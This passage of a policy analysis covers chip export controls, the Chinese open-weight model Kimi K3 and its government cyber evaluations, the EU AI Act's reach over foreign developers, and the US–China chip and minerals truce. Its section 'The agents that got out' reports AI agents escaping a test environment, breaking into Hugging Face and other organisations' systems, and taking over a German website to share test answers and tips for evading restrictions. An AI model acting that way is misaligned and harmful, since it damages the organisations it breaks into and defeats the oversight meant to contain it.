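| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | The same | Also put pressure on the parent and its managers in China |

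An operator of the first kind will almost certainly follow the American rule. It already turns away Chinese customers, so a ban on them would do it little harm, but without new chips it has no future business. An operator of the second kind faces a dilemma if its transformers or cooling equipment come from China. A Chinese subsidiary may have to keep its Chinese tenants and run its existing chips until they are obsolete.

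Checking customers is also risky. BIS expects operators to find out who ultimately owns a tenant, but another Chinese decree of 2026, number 834, restricts supply chain investigations inside China that break Chinese rules. Jones Day thinks it is aimed mainly at people who gather sensitive information for foreign sanctions. A Malaysian company that hires an investigator in Shanghai to trace a tenant's shareholders could be doing something close to that, and the JD.com finding suggests that Beijing cares a lot about such information.

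The Malaysian government could protect its companies by putting the American conditions into its own law. An operator that turned away a tenant under that law would be obeying the state where it is located, and China would have to take up the matter with Malaysia. Malaysia has already taken a step in this direction by telling operators not to serve Megaspeed.

### Kimi K3

Manus's code went to one buyer, whereas Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered the weights of its model Kimi K3 to everyone. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and within a day displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web programming. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released the weights under its own licence.

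The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 on cyberattacks before its weights came out, and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at such tasks. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

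The other test was the simulated company network on which K3 had reached step 17 of 32 on average. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

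The evaluators called these results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in, so a real network would be harder to attack. K3's overall cyber rating is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, and an ordinary customer would get less help from them. For a criminal with no special access, the gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the difference in scores. The tests also measured K3 as Moonshot supplied it, and anyone with the weights can train it further. AISI, the British centre, planned to test K3 again once it could download the weights.

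In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used an open DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### What a state can still control

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because every user depended on its servers. Moonshot can't do the same with K3, because a downloaded copy works without contacting the company and can be copied any number of times. China could order Moonshot to take the file down, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. Moonshot could sue someone for breaking its licence if it could find them and a court would hear the case, but their copy would keep working.

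A government can still influence who uses the file and what models follow it, and controlling chips is one way to do so. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. If those were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 1 million, a twelfth of the threshold in the November rule, so that rule will not stop a company from renting enough chips to use the model. Chip controls do more to limit how many users a company can serve or how quickly it can train a successor.

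Governments can also restrict hosting. Most people will never run K3 themselves and will use it through a cloud company, and the state where that company operates can order it to stop offering the model. That would deter casual users and law-abiding businesses, but a determined group could move to a host in another country or rent chips and load its own copy.

China has the most control over the next version of K3. Its laws bind Moonshot, and it can use exit bans to keep the company's engineers in the country. Without new releases, K3 would gradually fall behind, so control over new releases constrains foreign ministries and companies that rely on Chinese open models. It does less to limit misuse, because an old model remains dangerous as long as there are systems it can break into.

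### Beijing drafts a licence for weights

The day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reported. Three months later, on 16 October, his government proposed to limit open source when the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or license. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

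ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the part on large models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, use, safety and training efficiency.

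The United States used the first figure in its repealed control on weights. No released Chinese model had reached it by October, and the largest training runs were about a fifth of that size, so for now it would not apply to any of them. Four Chinese models, including K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could stay below that threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten condition would be harder to avoid, because rankings differ and the draft names no official one.

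The draft exempts weights that are already public, so K3 would be exempt. The 2025 American control had a much broader exemption, covering any weights a developer chose to publish. Under the Chinese draft, a developer would probably need permission to post a new model above the limits, though the ministries have not settled whether posting a file counts as an export. Since 16 October, they have required companies to register planned exports of the listed technologies, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open releases.

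China would license the files but leave access through apps, websites and programming interfaces outside the controls, whereas the US order of June 2026 was directed mainly at such hosted use. The Chinese approach is easier on foreign customers at first. But if developers respond by keeping their best models on their own servers, those customers will depend on a service that Beijing could later order closed, as Washington did with Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski had already warned that relying on open models carried more political risk than most people assumed.

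The draft would also give China a better legal basis for controlling another sale like that of Manus. Companies must already register a transfer of listed technology to a foreign owner, and under the final rules such a deal would need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad first. A claim to control what leaves China's own territory is much more conventional than a claim to cancel a sale in Singapore. The claim would become doubtful again if China applied the rule to technology that a company developed after it left.

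Some developers have changed their releases. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, but the draft may not be the cause, because Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Removing material about attacks from the training data makes misuse harder, but Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no method eliminates the risk.

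Public comment on the controls closed on 15 November, and Bloomberg still described them as a proposal two days later. Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off open models, though it is not doing so. That seems right for future releases. A developer with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish it before the rules become final, and anything it posts by then will be out of Beijing's reach.

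## The EU AI Act and models built outside Europe

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for supplying a model in Europe, because the EU can't stop a developer in California or Beijing from building one. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It may soon use that power. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two American companies, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

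### How a sale brings a developer under the Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The Act therefore covers Anthropic when it offers Claude to a bank in Frankfurt, and would do so even if Anthropic had no staff or servers in Europe.

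Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the Union, as when an agency in India uses an AI system to rank job applicants for a German employer. This provision applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools, and doesn't mention models. For a developer that supplies only a model, coverage depends on whether the model is on the EU market.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the Commission's questions, and must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. The Commission therefore has someone to deal with in the EU, but the appointment does not give it access to the weights.

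Developers must document their models, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The systemic risks include cyber offences and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed US control on weights. Open models are exempt from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risks.

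### Questions, tests and fines

The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. If these fail, the Commission can formally request documents and information. It sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

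If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

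The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge that power in court, because the Act itself provides only for requesting such measures and leaves the procedure to the Commission.

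Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, however little it sold in Europe. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

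### What stays in California

The Act does not let the Commission search a developer's premises over a model, so its officials cannot enter an office in San Francisco and copy the weights. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added inspections for AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model, but only at premises in the Union. The AI Office could search a company's Dublin office over its chatbot, with help from the Irish police if necessary, but would be unlikely to find the weights there.

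The Commission can collect a fine from a company's European bank accounts and other assets. American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments, so a developer with no assets in Europe could ignore one, but it would then have to give up ordinary business in Europe.

Before its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission relied on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began. In June, Anthropic agreed to provide access. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing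 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that it was unclear how much access the agency had.

The approaching deadline may have influenced Anthropic, but the Act would not have helped the Commission with a model that nobody in Europe could buy. A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, or sell it only in the United States, and have very few obligations to the Commission.

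The Act's strictest duties would apply to Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, but a fine or a withdrawal would not affect copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

### Controlling entry and controlling supply

The Commission's power over a developer depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, whereas the US government's power over Anthropic in June 2026 depended on the company and its weights being in the United States.

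| | EU control of market entry | US control by export licence |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can stop | Supply of the model in Europe | Supply of the model to foreigners |
| How a developer can avoid it | Leave the European market | Move the company and its weights abroad, if the government lets it |
| Who loses the model | European users | Users abroad, and in June 2026 Americans as well |
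| A model never offered in Europe | Outside the Act's market rules | Still within US control |

A European ban on a model with close rivals hurts the developer, because customers can switch to a competitor that complies. If the model is far better than the rest, the ban also hurts European companies and governments, which may press the Commission to settle. An export ban on such a model gives the developer's government more influence.

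The two powers could also conflict. If the Commission demanded access to a model while the Commerce Department forbade its developer to give foreigners access, the developer would almost certainly obey the U.S. government. It would then have to keep the model out of Europe or risk a fine for blocking an evaluation.

### The agents that got out

The planned investigations follow separate incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the case OpenAI disclosed in July, two of its models generated more than 700 agents, which worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). They had escaped from an isolated test environment, partly by using an unknown flaw in internal software. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner,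 Irregular, mistakenly left it connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Claude used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

In September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website. The agents used it to exchange test answers and tips for evading their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). This is the clearest known case of an effect inside the EU.

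Both companies report incidents to the AI Office, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said it had asked the companies on 6 November how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, though Bloomberg dates the requests to October. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

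As of 6 December the Commission had not opened proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies have a strong argument in the text. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. Neither passage makes an exception for a model that escapes.

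Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that a Commission official had argued that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in Article 2. The article's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but elsewhere the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and these break-ins were unplanned.

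The Commission has better arguments that don't depend on the escape. If a model was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it, the exclusion doesn't apply, since it covers only activity before a model's release. If the company released the model later, the Commission can rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Act is meant to allow some supervision before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is much weaker for a model that the developer never releases in Europe.

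The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026, after the break-ins that both disclosed in July. So they could also argue that the Commission can't punish conduct before 2 August. The Commission could reply that any failure to correct their risk assessments continued after that date.

Even if the exclusion protects the companies, it doesn't make the intrusions lawful. Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law. German prosecutors have jurisdiction over a break-in at a German website, though they would have trouble proving that anyone intended it.

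### The effects cases

The EU's claim over models that developers sell in Europe rests on old competition cases. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Commission had fined producers from the United States, Canada, Finland and other countries then outside the Community for fixing the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that jurisdiction depended on where the producers had implemented their agreement, and they had done so by selling in Europe. American exporters objected that US law allowed them to set export prices together. The Court answered that they faced no contradictory orders, because US law did not require them to do so.

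In *Gencor* (1999), a South African mining company wanted to merge its platinum business with that of the British company Lonrho. South Africa's competition authority had approved the merger, but the European Commission prohibited it. The EU's lower court upheld the ban because the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. In 1982 the Community had used much the same test to object to the US pipeline embargo.

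The Court of Justice openly accepted the effects test in *Intel* (2017). Intel had paid the Chinese company Lenovo to delay laptops that used a rival's chips, and had supplied Lenovo with Intel chips in China. The Court held that probable effects in Europe were enough, and that the Commission could look at Intel's strategy as a whole.

Selling access to a model in Frankfurt easily meets the *Wood Pulp* test. The takeover of a German website arguably meets the effects test, at least since July, when earlier break-ins made such a takeover easier to foresee. But these cases concern what the EU may regulate under international law. They can't extend the AI Act to conduct its legislators left out, which is a weakness in the Commission official's argument.

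### Rules that follow the product home

Many of the Act's duties concern work done abroad. Under the Act's preamble, for example, a developer selling in Europe needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law even if all the training took place elsewhere. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this "territorial extension" in a 2014 article in the *American Journal of Comparative Law*. A connection with EU territory, such as a sale, triggers the rule, but regulators must then consider what happened outside the EU. Scott distinguishes this from true extraterritoriality, where a rule needs no such connection. The US claim over chips in Johor is closer to true extraterritoriality.

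Other governments may still resist a law that applies only when a company enters EU territory. From 2012 the EU required airlines landing at its airports to pay for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over other countries. The Court of Justice had approved this in 2011, because the aircraft were in EU territory when the duty arose. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress allowed the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to do so. Fearing a trade war, the EU then suspended the charge for most flights to and from other continents, and has not brought it back.

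Companies often accept European rules without contesting them. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains why some apply them worldwide. The EU has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and it regulates sales to consumers, who can't easily move elsewhere. Companies extend the rules to other markets when making separate versions is impractical or too expensive.

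AI models meet that last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so it is likely to use one data policy and one risk-assessment process everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But a developer can easily control hosted access by country, so it can delay a European release or add safeguards only there. If it releases the weights openly, it can at least deny European users a licence. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models in 2024 gave no rights to companies based in the EU. The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is also doubtful, since the AI Office began with a 36-person team. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

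### Washington's objection

President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In August 2025 he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. It also maintains that its rules apply equally to companies from all countries. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under another law in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported.

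The Commission is right about jurisdiction, at least for models on sale in Europe. The American complaint about discrimination has a little more substance. The AI Act doesn't single out American companies, but its strictest duties apply mostly to them because they build most of the leading models. That is weak evidence of bias, since the same duties apply to Chinese developers and would apply to a European company with a comparable model.

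Trump has used a threat over chips to demand a change in European law, so the EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument. But the EU depends heavily on American chips and cloud services. In July it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, citing delays in technical standards and the burden on companies, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first under those powers, and Trump could respond with tariffs on industries unrelated to AI.

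## The US–China truce on chips and minerals

Like Europe, China depends on American chips, but it has more to withhold in return. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers and weapons makers need, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed that each country would suspend several restrictions on the other. No court can enforce the agreement, and each government published its own account of the terms. Both have still renewed the main suspensions, and China renewed one of them a week after the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026.

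### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

On 29 September 2025, four months after the two countries had agreed to cut tariffs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Until then BIS had to list each legally separate subsidiary by name, so a listed company could set up a new one and keep buying through it. Under the "affiliates rule", which BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 per cent. BIS adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a company in which two listed companies hold 30 and 20 per cent, an example given in the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

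The rule moved much of the work to sellers, who must find out who owns each customer and are liable even for an innocent mistake. The rule could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to Liu in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures".

Those came ten days later, as export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. In one of the new documents, Notice 61, China claimed authority over goods made outside its borders. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the notice as the ministry's first detailed interpretation of its power to do this. The notice covered certain foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal chipmakers use to coat silicon wafers, if Chinese rare earths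 made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

Suppose a German company sells €100,000 worth of such magnets to a carmaker in Ohio. Under Notice 61, €100 worth of Chinese rare earths would have been enough to require a Chinese licence. The usual American limit for controlled US content is 25 per cent, or €25,000 for the same shipment.

The notice also resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It covered listed items that a foreign factory made with Chinese smelting or magnet-making technology, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. China adopted the 50 per cent test as well. *MOFCOM Notice 2025 61* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the ministry would in principle refuse licences to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies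 held at least half the shares. The ministry would review applications connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, case by case.

Trump replied by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November. The tariff never took effect, and neither did China's claim over foreign-made goods, which was due to start on 1 December.

### What each side gave up at Busan

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms as Washington understood them. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China would suspend the October controls worldwide, drop its retaliation against American companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling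 gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.

Both governments suspended their measures rather than repealing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the affiliates rule and reinstates it a year later unless BIS extends the pause. China's suspensions had end dates too. Either government could therefore resume the conflict by letting its suspensions expire, which makes the threat to do so easy to carry out and easy to believe. Preserving the truce requires both governments to keep renewing their suspensions.

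The accounts could also lead to a dispute over rare earths. The White House wrote that China would issue general licences, and that this meant the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. But the Chinese suspension covered only six announcements from October, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). A licensing requirement for seven rare earths, imposed in April 2025, remained. General licences would make that requirement much less burdensome, but only if Chinese officials issued them widely and quickly.

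### A year of partial restraint

In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a concession the White House had not listed among the Busan terms. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, with a second limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, but the newer B200 does not.

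An exporter must keep these sales within the cap of half the American sales volume and certify that they will not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The easier review applies only to chips that go from the United States to China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for a Chinese company's data centres elsewhere, so a Shanghai company has a better chance of getting H200s at home than in Johor, Malaysia.

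The two governments kept adding restrictions in other fields. In June, after Washington enlarged a blacklist, China imposed export controls on ten American companies in defence, aerospace and rare earths, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). In July the US telecoms regulator restricted foreign-made robots. It had already acted against Chinese drones, routers and testing laboratories.

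China responded on 5 August. It began individually reviewing every export of drones and drone parts to the United States, opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and banned dealings with six American organisations over sanctions related to Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that China also suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies and blacklisted an American testing company that it accused of helping the regulator.

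The commerce ministry called these measures "overall restrained", which is fair because several targeted the same sectors as the American measures and none changed the suspended mineral controls.

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule on 5 November without giving a substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China extended its suspension of the October controls on 9 November, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

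A week later Washington published its rule on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed critical mineral exports. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

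### The deadline of 27 November

On 24 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. The ban would otherwise have returned on 27 November, so China could have retaliated without issuing a new order.

The extended suspension covers only the second clause of China's 2024 notice, which bans these exports to the United States in general and requires stricter checks on graphite. The first clause, which bans exports to American military users or for military purposes, stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). General licensing requirements also remain, so an American chip factory can apply for gallium but a missile maker can't.

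In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, noted that the new date falls close to the end of the truce. The date is seventeen days after the truce ends, so Beijing can wait to see whether Washington renews it before deciding about gallium. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies will then still have three weeks to obtain their American licences.

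The United States did not return the gesture, and the next day it announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November China said that exporters of certain walking robots and their parts would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats this as a response to the American robot restrictions of July. The ministry cited uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Neither account links the robot controls to the chip rule, and by the end of November China had not announced any countermeasure that it linked to the rule.

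### When restraint pays

Game theorists model this kind of problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. The table applies this model to the tacit understanding, with Washington's payoff first in each cell and Beijing's second. The numbers are conventional and don't measure real economic effects.

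| | China lets minerals flow | China cuts minerals off |
|---|---|---|
| **US adds no chip controls** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US adds chip controls** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two governments met only once, Washington would add controls whatever Beijing did. Its payoff would be 5 instead of 3 if Beijing held back, and 1 instead of 0 if Beijing added controls too. Beijing would reason the same way, so each would end up with 1. Repeated dealings can change this result because a government that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

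Let T be the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates (5), R the payoff from mutual cooperation (3) and P the payoff when both cheat (1). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one. δ is low if the government is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Suppose the other side detects a breach with probability q and then stops cooperating for good.

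1. Cheating once brings an immediate gain of T − R, which is 2.
2. If the other side detects it, the cheat receives P instead of R in every later round, a loss of R − P, which is also 2.
3. The loss in the next round counts for δ(R − P) today, the one after that for δ²(R − P), and so on. The series adds up to δ/(1 − δ) · (R − P).
4. The loss occurs only if the other side detects the breach, so its expected size is q times that sum.

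A government will cooperate if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

*T − R ≤ q · δ/(1 − δ) · (R − P)*

With these payoffs, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). δ must be at least 0.5 if every breach is detected (q = 1), 0.67 if half are, and 0.83 if one in five is. The same thresholds apply to a government that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught.

Washington's promises are much easier to check than Beijing's. Washington has to publish any new chip rule, so q is close to 1. A Chinese official who delays a magnet licence on purpose looks much like one who is merely slow, so q is low. Under the model, China would therefore be more tempted to slow down deliveries than to reimpose a ban. American officials do complain that rare earths arrive too slowly and in too small quantities. These complaints fit the prediction but don't prove that the delays are deliberate.

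### Where the model fits badly

The calculation assumes that both governments recognise a breach when it happens. In November 2026 they disagreed on whether one had occurred, and each could believe it was the injured party. Washington presented the chip rule as closing a loophole, and Beijing saw it as a new restriction. Ten days before the rule, American officials had told China to carry out its commitments on rare earths and farm goods, while China complained of recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

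Such disputes make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose a government wrongly concludes in one honest round out of ten that the other has cheated, and then ends cooperation for good. If it detects half of real breaches, the minimum δ rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If it detects only one in five, no value below 1 is enough. Even if both governments were honest, their truce would last ten rounds on average.

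Governments can limit that damage by punishing for a while and then resuming cooperation, as the United States and China did in 2025, but a shorter punishment deters less. With the payoffs above and certain detection, two rounds of punishment are enough only if δ is at least 0.62. One round is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

The model's payoffs may also be wrong for China. In the model, a government that cooperates while the other cheats gets 0, the worst result. Yet after the November rule, China still had lower tariffs and some chance of buying H200s. If it prefers that to an open trade war, the game is "chicken", in which both sides do worst when both cheat, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. China's threat to punish cheating permanently is then hard to believe, so Washington can cheat more without retaliation.

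Under the truce, the two governments are also negotiating over tariffs, soybeans, coal, fentanyl and AI safety, so either can answer a breach on one subject with pressure on another. This makes it hard to tell when neither side owes the other anything. China tells Washington it will buy more farm goods if both sides carry out a planned tariff cut, while Washington wants the purchases China has already promised.

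Neither government acts as one, and the US Treasury and Commerce Department are unusually open about their disagreement over chip controls. Trump has put off tougher chip limits, but Democrats, who want them, won both houses of Congress in November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that China doesn't really know whom it can talk to.

These divisions help to explain China's patience. Chinese officials see Trump as a check on his harder-line colleagues, so cutting off minerals might weaken the person they most want to deal with. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in an article carried by NDTV that Trump was Xi's "best option" and that China should hold off on rare-earth controls. But the harder-liners could conclude from China's restraint that new US controls provoke little retaliation. The truce is also likely to end sooner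 than one between two states would, because it depends on two men and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

An expiry date also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The truce outlived its expiry date of November 2026 because neither government treated it as final. Cooperation therefore depends on how likely the two governments think renewal is. If both put the chance at 80 per cent each time, δ can't be higher than 0.8. That would be enough to sustain cooperation if they detected half of all breaches, but not if they detected one in five.

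### Reciprocity, reputation and exclusion

The payoffs in the table come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated game. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) he reported that a very simple program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Keohane applied the idea to international relations in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that institutions help states cooperate by giving them information about each other's conduct.

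Events in the autumn of 2025 followed tit for tat closely. China answered an ownership rule with an ownership rule, and the two governments then suspended both at almost the same time. The August measures were similar. In November 2026, however, China threatened to retaliate but kept exporting the minerals. In a 1995 paper, Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu found that where players make mistakes, reciprocity works better if they sometimes leave a breach unpunished. China may be doing that, or it may be waiting for January.

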